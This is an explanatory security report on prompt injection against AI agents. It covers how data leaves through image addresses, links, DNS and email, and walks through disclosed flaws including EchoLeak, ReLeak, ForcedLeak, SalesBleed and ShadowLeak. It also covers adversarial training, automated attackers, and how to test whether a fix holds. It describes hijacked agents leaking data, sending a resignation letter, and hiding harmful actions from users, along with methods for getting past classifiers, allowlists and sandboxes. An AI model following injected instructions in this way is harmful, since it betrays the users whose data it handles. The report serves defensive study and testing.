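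Anthropic has since moved away from asking users to approve actions. Claude in Chrome's side panel now defaults to automatic approval wherever it runs as part of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. This is probably safer for someone who would have clicked through the prompts anyway, based on the evidence from Claude Code. But a classifier is still a soft guardrail, and a careful user who makes a few important decisions a day may do better approving actions manually. Anthropic suggests considering manual approval for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

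### An agent that reads email but not payroll

Suppose Dana's employer wants an agent to summarise her mail and never to reach the payroll system or the company's passwords. The firm's first decision should be whether the agent needs a browser at all. A connected mail app does the same job without access to Dana's other signed-in sites. In a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, the administrator could set it up like this:

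1. Give Dana's group access to the mail app, and enable only the actions that read mail. The agent then can't send or forward messages, or change the mailbox's forwarding rules.
2. Leave every other app off for the group, including payroll, file storage and the customer database.
3. Assign the group to a Lockdown Mode role, which limits browsing to cached pages and disables agent mode.
4. Keep Codex's internet access off for the same people, because Lockdown Mode doesn't cover it.
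5. Stop payroll and the password manager from sending reset links or sign-in codes to Dana's mailbox, and protect both with a second factor that doesn't use email.

The last step is easy to forget because it doesn't involve the agent's settings. An agent that can read mail can also read password reset emails and sign-in codes. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity used this against Slack and X accounts by requesting a sign-in code or password reset, then having the hijacked agent retrieve the code from the victim's Gmail.

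If the firm's mail works only in a browser, the administrator can get fairly close to the same result. Dana would run the agent in a separate browser profile that is signed in only to her mail and has no password manager installed. In Comet, the administrator would turn the assistant off in general and set the mail site to Read Only. Claude in Chrome has no documented per-site read-only setting, so the allowlist would contain only the mail site, and Dana would have to approve anything before the agent sent it. The entry should be as narrow as the product permits, since some providers run mail, file storage and saved passwords under one domain.

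Either way, somebody should test the setup with dummy data before Dana uses it. The tester can ask the agent to open the payroll site and the password vault, first by name and then through a link in a test email. Every attempt should fail, and the firm should repeat the test when the vendor changes the product.

The agent can still read everything in the mailbox, including any payslip sent as an attachment. It can also still follow a stranger's instructions about what to tell Dana, such as a false account number for a supplier, and none of these settings would stop her from paying into that account. She can protect the firm by ringing the supplier, on a number she already had, before she changes the account details.

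## Closing the routes by which data leaves

When researchers show that injected text can make an agent leak data, the vendor usually closes the exfiltration route but doesn't prevent the injection itself. A stranger's email can still steer the agent, but the agent can't send the stranger data through the reported route. Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI have all fixed agents this way since 2025, and each time researchers later got data out by another route.

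It makes sense to start by blocking the ways an agent can send data out, because they are limited in number and ordinary code can block them, while injected text can take endless forms. Blocking them also disrupts customers' work less than restricting what the agent reads. Dana would hardly notice if her assistant stopped showing pictures from unknown websites, but as a bookkeeper, she would have little use for one that ignored all mail from strangers.

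### How data gets out

Most of these routes exist for other purposes. A web address can contain data, so if the model writes bank details into the address of an image, whoever runs that image's server can read them. Browsers load images automatically, without a click from the user. Zenity traces this technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against a Bing agent. By mid-2025, Willison (2025) had seen similar attacks in a dozen products.

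Websites can limit image loading with a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. Data can still leave through a listed site if an attacker can exploit that site.

Links can carry data in the same way. A link normally needs a click, but many chat programs automatically fetch the linked page to show a preview. An agent with a browsing tool can also request a page, often from the vendor's servers, where the customer's network monitoring can't detect the request.

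Data can also leave through name lookups, a less obvious route. Before a computer contacts a website, it has to look up the numeric address for the site's name, and a server run by the name's owner may answer the query. If the name contains stolen data, the owner can read it on that server, even if a filter then stops the page from loading.

Outgoing email is the simplest route of all, since the agent only has to use a permission that it already has.

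### Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak

EchoLeak used the image route. An attacker emailed an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with relevant material. The model followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive data from the other material into an image's address. The employee's browser then sent the data out when it requested the image.

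Microsoft had three defences against this, and Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past all of them. A classifier that looks for injected text missed the email. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's replies missed one written in a less common format. The Content Security Policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other sites. The browser therefore contacted the Microsoft service, which passed the data on to the attacker.

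The classifier was the only soft guardrail in the sense used for Comet. The link filter and the policy were ordinary code with gaps in their rules. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said customers didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

The next widely reported Copilot leak was in a different product, the consumer version called Copilot Personal. *Reprompt*, by the security firm Varonis, describes an attack developed by the firm's own researchers. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and the link contained instructions for Copilot. HelixCipher's *One Click Is All It Takes* explains that repeating a request got round Copilot's initial protections against leaks, and the attacker's server could then send further instructions. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*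 (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Reprompt provides little evidence about whether the EchoLeak fix held, because it attacked a different product from a different starting point.

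In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that needed one click on a Microsoft link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details, company files and sign-in codes among the data the attack could steal. The attack combined three weaknesses, including a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, and an entry for Bing in the Content Security Policy. Like the service in EchoLeak, Bing would fetch an outside address on request, so it became what the researchers described to TechRadar as "an unwitting exfiltration proxy".

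Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, and Varonis disclosed it on 15 June (Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*). The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports CVSS scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, although Microsoft labelled the flaw critical. TechRadar's "10/10" score seems to be a misreading of that label.

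### ReLeak: three more exits

On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three further ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. The team now works as Cato AI Labs, because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. As with EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email that the victim never had to open, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out what happened next in each attack:

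- Copilot put data into an image's address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's background processing of the file sent the data out.
- Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that runs Python in a sandbox, sent data directly to an outside server after the researchers broke the sandbox's isolation.

The document route is hard for a user to notice. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. The code interpreter flaw is a plainer failure, since Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such sandboxes have no network traffic in or out. Microsoft raised its score for that flaw from 7.4 to 8.6.

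Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the documents on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November.

The Bing route is the most awkward of the three for Microsoft, which had fixed SearchLeak only weeks before Cato's reports. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel. The June fix may have dealt only with the link that started the attack, or it may have blocked one way of using Bing and missed another. The later attack was easier to carry out because it no longer needed a click.

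The other two routes depended on things Copilot could do besides answering questions, such as writing files and running code. Faisal concludes that each new ability gave data another way to leave. Cato says "too little progress has been made". It sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft did have to close three of these routes in one product in two months.

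### ShareLeak and the patch that may or may not have worked

Companies use another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, to build their own agents. Capsule Security found that a stranger could hijack such an agent by typing instructions into the comment box of an online form. The agent then looked up customer data in the company's SharePoint lists and sent it to the attacker through Outlook. Claw Times reports that the company's data loss prevention software, which is supposed to catch sensitive data leaving the company, wasn't triggered because the agent had used an authorised Outlook action.

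Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the vulnerability a score of 7.5. Capsule published its findings three months after the patch, and the press took them as evidence that the patch had failed. VentureBeat ran the headline *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, and Claw Times wrote that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration".

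The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. Claw Times bases the claim on Capsule's testing, in which Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the data left anyway. That is a serious failure, but Claw Times doesn't date the test, and Capsule must have done much of its testing before it reported the flaw in November. To show that the patch failed, Capsule would need a successful attack from after 15 January, with the date and the version of the agent. Without one, the claim is possible but unproven.

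### Salesforce's Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. Many Salesforce customers put a form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites, and whatever a visitor types into it becomes a record in the CRM. A stranger can therefore get text to the agent without logging in or sending an email.

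Researchers have disclosed three data leaks that start from a public lead form. The first, ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4. The security firm Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, and the details became public on 25 September, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). Agentforce's Content Security Policy still approved a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire. Noma's researchers registered the domain, so the browser allowed image requests that carried customer data to their server.

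Salesforce corrected the policy and secured the expired domain, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes. It also introduced Trusted URLs, a mechanism that stops the agent from producing links to domains outside an approved list. Willison (2025) describes the same repair. It went well beyond the single expired domain and is about as good as a fix for one data route gets, but it covered only web addresses.

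In Capsule's second finding, PipeLeak, text in a public lead form made the agent retrieve CRM data and email it out, and Capsule found no limit on the amount. The list of trusted addresses did not prevent this because the agent never had to produce a link. CSO Online (2026) covered ShareLeak and PipeLeak in April 2026 and noted that only one had a CVE number. Salesforce had issued no advisory for PipeLeak. After the press reports, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask a person for confirmation by default before taking email-based actions.

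That left other channels open. Zenity Labs reported SalesBleed, a set of three problems, on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains all three. Trusted URLs misread some addresses, so the agent could again put customer data into an image's address. Slack, a workplace chat program, could also leak the data because it automatically fetched linked pages to make previews. Finally, the agent could reply in Slack discussions without approval and without showing who had triggered the message, so an outsider could use it to phish staff.

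Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that the data left through DNS lookups, while Antipov describes a request to the attacker's server. Both may be describing the same event, because loading an image from a domain normally begins with a DNS lookup.

The request could already have gone out when Agentforce told the employee that security rules had blocked the content. The malicious record also stayed in the CRM, so the attack could run again each time somebody asked the agent about that lead.

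Salesforce finished repairing Trusted URLs on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the repair the next day. On 20 August, Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who was behind them. The last change, which Zenity confirmed on 21 September, makes the agent ask the user before it posts in Slack. Salesforce had added the same safeguard for email in April, so an attacker who could no longer use email could still have used Slack through the summer. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that SalesBleed has no CVE number and that there is no public evidence of real attacks.

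### OpenAI's research agent

OpenAI's deep research agent can read web pages and connected accounts, such as email. In June 2025 the security firm Radware reported that a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent collect personal data from the user's Gmail account and send it out. In this attack, which Radware called ShadowLeak, the agent used its own browsing tool to request a page on the attacker's server, with the data in the page's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers and did not pass through the user's browser or the employer's network, so a Content Security Policy would not have blocked it.

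OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August, and Radware published the vulnerability in September. The fix targeted the attack's mechanism directly. ChatGPT could still open an address it found, but it could no longer add anything to it.

Radware reported a bypass, ZombieAgent, on 26 September 2025. The attacker supplied a set of complete URLs in advance, so the agent didn't need to add anything to them. The agent leaked the data a small piece at a time through which URLs it opened and in what order. Radware also used ChatGPT's memory feature to keep the hostile instructions active across conversations. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, and Radware published the details in January 2026. ChatGPT now refuses to open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it in the chat.

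The second rule is much closer to an allowlist. An address that was public before the agent read Dana's mail can't contain her bank details, but an address written for the attack can serve as a signal.

### The sequences side by side

| Flaw and finder | Reported and fixed | CVSS score | Click needed? | Route out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | | | | | |
| EchoLeak, Aim Labs | January to May 2025 | 9.3 | No | Image, through an approved Microsoft service | Repaired the reported chain |
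| Reprompt, Varonis | August 2025 to January 2026 | – | Yes | Requests to the attacker's server | Repaired the reported chain |
| ShareLeak, Capsule | 24 November 2025 to 15 January 2026 | 7.5 | No | Outlook email | Patched Copilot Studio; effect disputed |
| SearchLeak, Varonis | Fixed early June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 | Yes | Image, through Bing | Repaired the reported chain |
| ReLeak, Cato | July and August to 15 November 2026 | 8.6 for the code interpreter | No | Image through Bing; saved documents; code interpreter | Closed three exits separately |
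| **Salesforce** | | | | | |
| ForcedLeak, Noma | 28 July to 8 September 2025 | 9.4 | No | Image, through an expired approved domain | Secured the domain, added Trusted URLs |
| PipeLeak, Capsule | Fixed by April 2026 | No CVE | No | Email | Confirmation before email actions |
| SalesBleed, Zenity Labs | 1 June to 21 September 2026 | No CVE | No | Image; Slack preview | Repaired Trusted URLs, added confirmation in Slack |
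| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| ShadowLeak, Radware | June to August 2025 | – | No | Agent's own web request | No additions to addresses |
| ZombieAgent, Radware | 26 September to 16 December 2025 | – | No | Choice among prepared addresses | Only public or user-supplied links |

### Whether the fixes made attacks harder

OpenAI's first fix made data harder to extract. Before it, one request could carry a whole record. Afterwards, the attacker had to extract the record in pieces. If each request leaks one character and succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 22-character account number arrives complete in only about 32% of attempts (0.95²²). The attacker can try again, but a long series of odd requests also gives OpenAI more chances to notice.

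The Salesforce sequence is less encouraging. Noma had to find and register an expired domain. After Salesforce closed that route, Capsule needed only an agent that could send email, which was arguably less work. Attackers will use the easiest exit, so making one harder to use achieves little while another is open. If Dana's firm blocks images in her assistant's replies but lets it email any address, a thief will have it email the data instead. After the April change, though, Zenity had to find errors in the address check or use Slack, which looks like progress.

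The table shows no steady trend for Microsoft. EchoLeak needed no click, Reprompt and SearchLeak needed one, and ReLeak needed none. Varonis and Cato attacked different features from different starting points, so this sequence doesn't show that a defence improved and then collapsed. EchoLeak's finders had to look for new routes when they returned to the same product a year later, so some of the old ones had presumably closed.

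Antipov reports that AI agents, guided by Cato's researchers, wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. A fix that forces an attacker into another week of trial and error is less useful if software can do that work.

### One cause or several

All of these attacks depend on the model following instructions in text it should only read. Cato identifies this as Copilot's underlying weakness, and Zenity attributes SalesBleed to what amounts to the "lethal trifecta". UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* says the SearchLeak patch closed one path but left the architecture unchanged.

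Vendors still bear some responsibility, because they can find some of these flaws without solving prompt injection. An expired domain on an approved list is an ordinary administrative mistake, and so is a sandbox that can reach the internet when the manual says it can't. A vendor could have found both by auditing the routes by which data can leave its system, and it would have had good reason to do so after the first report.

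Two of these mistakes recur. The first is to approve an address without checking what its server does with a request. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks all went through a Microsoft service that would contact an outside server, and each time the browser's policy allowed the request. Approving a site that forwards requests to any address in effect approves every address. The vendor needs to check whether an outsider can own each entry on the list, redirect it or make it fetch something.

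The other is a check that comes too late. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the ShareLeak request, but the data still left. The browser had already requested the content when Agentforce announced that it had blocked it. In one version of the Comet attack, the warning came after the passwords had been sent. These systems detected a problem and lacked only a rule that no data leaves until the check has finished. Such a rule would slow replies a little, which may be why vendors avoid it.

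### Why the table can't give a failure rate

The table can't show how often fixes to exfiltration routes fail, because it includes only attacks that worked. If researchers had tested 20 fixes and got past five, the failure rate would be 25%. If they had tested 500 and got past five, the rate would be 1%, but the public would read the same five write-ups. A team that spends a month on Copilot and finds nothing rarely publishes the result, and a security firm has no reason to promote it.

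Even the number of failures is uncertain. ReLeak could count as one finding or three. Reprompt and ShareLeak are new flaws in other products rather than bypasses of the EchoLeak fix, so they don't show that it failed. The clearest cases of a researcher defeating an earlier fix are ZombieAgent, which bypassed OpenAI's rule about addresses, and the part of SalesBleed that bypassed Trusted URLs. PipeLeak avoided Trusted URLs rather than defeating it, and the second Bing route may or may not have defeated whatever Microsoft changed in June.

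The table is also a poor basis for comparing vendors. Microsoft has the most rows, but it also sells assistants to many companies, pays for reports and assigns CVE numbers to some flaws it fixes on its own servers. A vendor that did none of this might not appear at all.

The lack of known victims does not show that the fixes came in time. Cato knew of no real attacks using the ReLeak flaws when it published, and analysts found none for EchoLeak. But in SearchLeak the victim saw only a normal search session, and in ShadowLeak the data never crossed the victim's network. The vendors hold the server logs that could show whether anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed. They also know how many attempts their own testers make against each fix and how many succeed, which are the numbers needed to calculate a failure rate.

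## Training and filtering against injection, and testing whether a fix holds

Closing an exit doesn't make the model harder to steer. To make injections work less often, vendors train the model on attacks, mark outside text as untrusted and run detectors alongside the model. These soft guardrails can stop attacks that no address list would catch, such as an email that gets Dana's assistant to report a false account number. They also fail some of the time, so a vendor that fixes a flaw this way has to measure how often, which is easy to do badly.

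### How the guardrails work

To train a model against injection, a developer builds practice tasks, such as summarising a mailbox in which one message contains hostile instructions, and has the model attempt them many times. The training rewards attempts that finish the user's task and ignore the injected text, which makes that behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will then also ignore injections it has never seen. The training works best against attacks that resemble the practice ones, and nobody can anticipate every attack.

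Marking gives the model a clue about where text came from. The application puts a stranger's email, for example, between special markers or in a slot reserved for tool output, and the developer trains the model to treat anything there as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Some developers also train an instruction hierarchy, in which the user's requests take priority over anything in an email or on a web page.

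The markers don't force the model to obey them, however, and models also seem to infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who removed the style of attack texts while preserving their meaning to a human reader. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers call the problem "role confusion". If style matters this much, a stranger who finds the right style may be able to cancel out the markers.

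A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model. It can read incoming text before the agent does, look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity, or review an action before the agent takes it. The main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. In a million emails, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 harmless emails, so about 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. If the vendor blocked every flagged email, customers would soon complain. The vendor can make the detector less sensitive, but then more attacks get through.

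### Automated attackers

Training needs a steady supply of new attacks, and human testers are slow. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for the company's Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It works in a loop:

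1. The attacker drafts an injection, such as a hostile email.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent against the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the simulation several times before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that beat it, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

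OpenAI keeps the agent's full reasoning private, which gives its own attacker an advantage over outsiders. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI sent a newly trained model to all Atlas users but didn't publish success rates before and after the update, so outsiders couldn't judge how much it helped.

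OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a successor to the company's earlier attacker. The new model, also called GPT-Red, trained at the same time as a group of defenders. It earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted and still completed its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, had a peak success rate above 95% against GPT-5.1 but worked less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

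OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That rate is impressive, but Dana's problem is indirect injection. OpenAI reports scores above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks, so up to 3% of those tests may have failed. OpenAI used scenarios it had kept out of training, but the attacker was the one GPT-5.6 had trained against, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers that use different methods.

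GPT-Red can also attack products outside OpenAI's control. Andon Labs supplied an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

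### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The most detailed public evidence on indirect injection comes from a contest with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and AI labs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

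Each scenario gave participants a conversation in progress, a specific harmful action to cause, and one place to put their text, such as the body of a marketing email. They could see the agent's response, revise their text and try again, so these were adaptive attacks. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, showed no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The models' names were hidden so that participants couldn't pick the one with the worst reputation.

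464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates count only attacks in which the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid it in 24% of such cases, so it probably took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. If Dana's assistant sends her bank details to a stranger and then tells her, she can ring the bank, but the stranger still has the details.

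Some of the other results bear directly on how to test a fix:

- The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of attacks that worked, even against the strongest models.
- One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios the organisers had designed and on nine models.
- The 44 attacks in the follow-up set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones.
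- When the team reran successful attacks against the same model, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, which did comparatively well on this measure, the team could promise only that at least half worked again.

The team shared the attacks much as a researcher would report a vulnerability. It gave each lab involved the attacks on that lab's own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. It published only 95, all of which had worked against the open-weight model Qwen but not against any closed model.

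Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because a real stranger wouldn't see the conversation or know which tools the agent had. That is fair with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but a more skilled attacker can succeed more often. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on a copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A vendor relying on the human result would have thought most of those scenarios safe.

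### What a success rate means over many tries

All these percentages are per attempt, and attackers rarely stop at one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
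|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Dana might notice a hundred emails, so the attacker can instead send one email to each of a hundred bookkeepers. The odds of getting into at least one mailbox are the same.

By the same reasoning, a clean test only puts an upper limit on an attack's success rate. Suppose a vendor tries an attack 100 times after a fix and it never works. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, but the approximation is less accurate for small tests. After ten clean tries it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

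Real injection attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety-test document Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 tries. The measured success rate was 78.6% after 200 tries.

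This is probably because the targets differed. The attack succeeded almost at once against some, but failed in all 200 tries against about a fifth. In an extreme case, where it always worked on 18 targets in 100 and never on the rest, the first try would succeed 18% of the time and the next 199 would add nothing. The formula overstates the danger in a case like this. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded against 57.1% of targets within 200 tries, so the safeguards protected only about a quarter of the targets that would otherwise have been compromised.

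An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than the formula implies, because later emails are better than earlier ones. The attacker may also find a text that works nearly every time, after which the earlier failures no longer matter. However, a vendor may notice a run of strange messages and block the account. The formula is a useful first estimate, but not a reliable measure of the risk to a particular customer.

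### Zero on a fixed list

A low rate can also mean that the tester used old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, for adaptive attacks that easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks, a related problem, using hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

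A more recent case is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and a chart from Anthropic's Boris Cherny showed no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that Cherny credited a combination of model training, probes on the input and a classifier that judges intent. Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, then built an attack aimed at this set-up. In a small sample, it ran code on the user's machine in 60% to 80% of attempts.

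Both results can be right. If the 720 tries were independent, seeing no successes would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, and if they always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 tries and the limit is about 4%. More importantly, both limits apply only to attacks like the ones on the list, and Rehberger's attack wasn't on it. He recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, whatever the classifier's score.

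### The figures for recent models

Labs now publish prompt injection test results with most major models, and the models change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The figures below are for slightly older models.

Adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

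鲍 reports OpenAI's October results in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. In tests using GPT-Red's methods, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect injection and GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, scored 95.80%. Both models scored above 99.7% on a test of the instruction hierarchy, so indirect injection remains the harder problem.

| Model and setting | Adaptive attack? | Tries | Attacks that worked | Reported by |
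|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no extra safeguards | Probably | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | Probably | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, auto mode, 72 scenarios | Apparently not | 10 per scenario | 0.00% | wunderwuzzi |
| Claude Opus 5, auto mode, one targeted attack | Yes | Small sample | 60–80% | wunderwuzzi |
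| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | GPT-Red's methods | – | 2.87% | 鲍 |
| GPT-6 Luna, indirect injection | GPT-Red's methods | – | 4.20% | 鲍 |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of tries all differ. The two results for Opus 5 show how much the choice of attack matters. The 0.41% for Fable 5 appears to be the rate per attempt, in which case 200 independent tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. It would be a far stronger result if it were the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 tries. Assuming that each test of GPT-6 Sol was one attempt, an attacker as good as OpenAI's would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent tries.

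Google's models have improved too. In Dziemian and colleagues' follow-up, the saved attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a version of Gemini 4. The claim is partly advertising, but if it is true, the zero scores on other benchmarks showed only that their attacks had stopped working.

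### Judging a fix

Suppose the maker of Dana's assistant says it has fixed the flaw by training the model and adding a detector. The researcher who reported the flaw, or the vendor's own testers, can check this in stages, using test accounts and dummy data. Automated testing can involve thousands of messages, so an outsider should first check that the vendor's rules allow it.

1. **Replay the original attack.** Use the same email, settings and request as in the report, and enough tries to compare the two rates.
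2. **Change the wording and the language.** A detector may have learned the reported email's phrases. Keep some versions close to the original in style, because a flat paraphrase may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the fix.
3. **Change the entry point.** Put the instructions in an attachment, a calendar invitation or a web page. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way in 16.2% of attempts when it worked from screenshots and 8.9% when it used ordinary tools, so a result from one channel doesn't carry over to another.
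4. **Change the capability.** Ask the agent to delete a message, create a forwarding rule or give Dana a false summary. A fix that recognises only an attempt to forward mail will miss these.
5. **Let an attacker adapt.** Give a skilled person or an automated attacker the agent's responses and a fixed budget of tries, and record how many it takes to succeed. Zenity Labs did something like this by hand when it found its way past Comet's first file block.
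6. **Check ordinary work.** Run a set of harmless tasks before and after the fix, including emails that contain legitimate instructions, such as "please send the signed form to Priya".
7. **Repeat the tests after each model update,** and after changes to the detector, the tools or the agent's default settings.

Ordinary work deserves more attention in these tests than it usually gets, because a model can avoid every injection by refusing everything. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and found no loss of normal abilities. But 鲍 reports OpenAI's observation that, as its models become more intelligent, they sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An assistant that makes this mistake might ignore a real warning from Dana's IT department.

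In an invented set of results, the stranger's email worked in 35 of 50 tries before the fix. Afterwards the testers find this:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Ten rewordings, two of them in other languages | 31 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Same instructions in a calendar invitation | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Email asks for a false summary | 30 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
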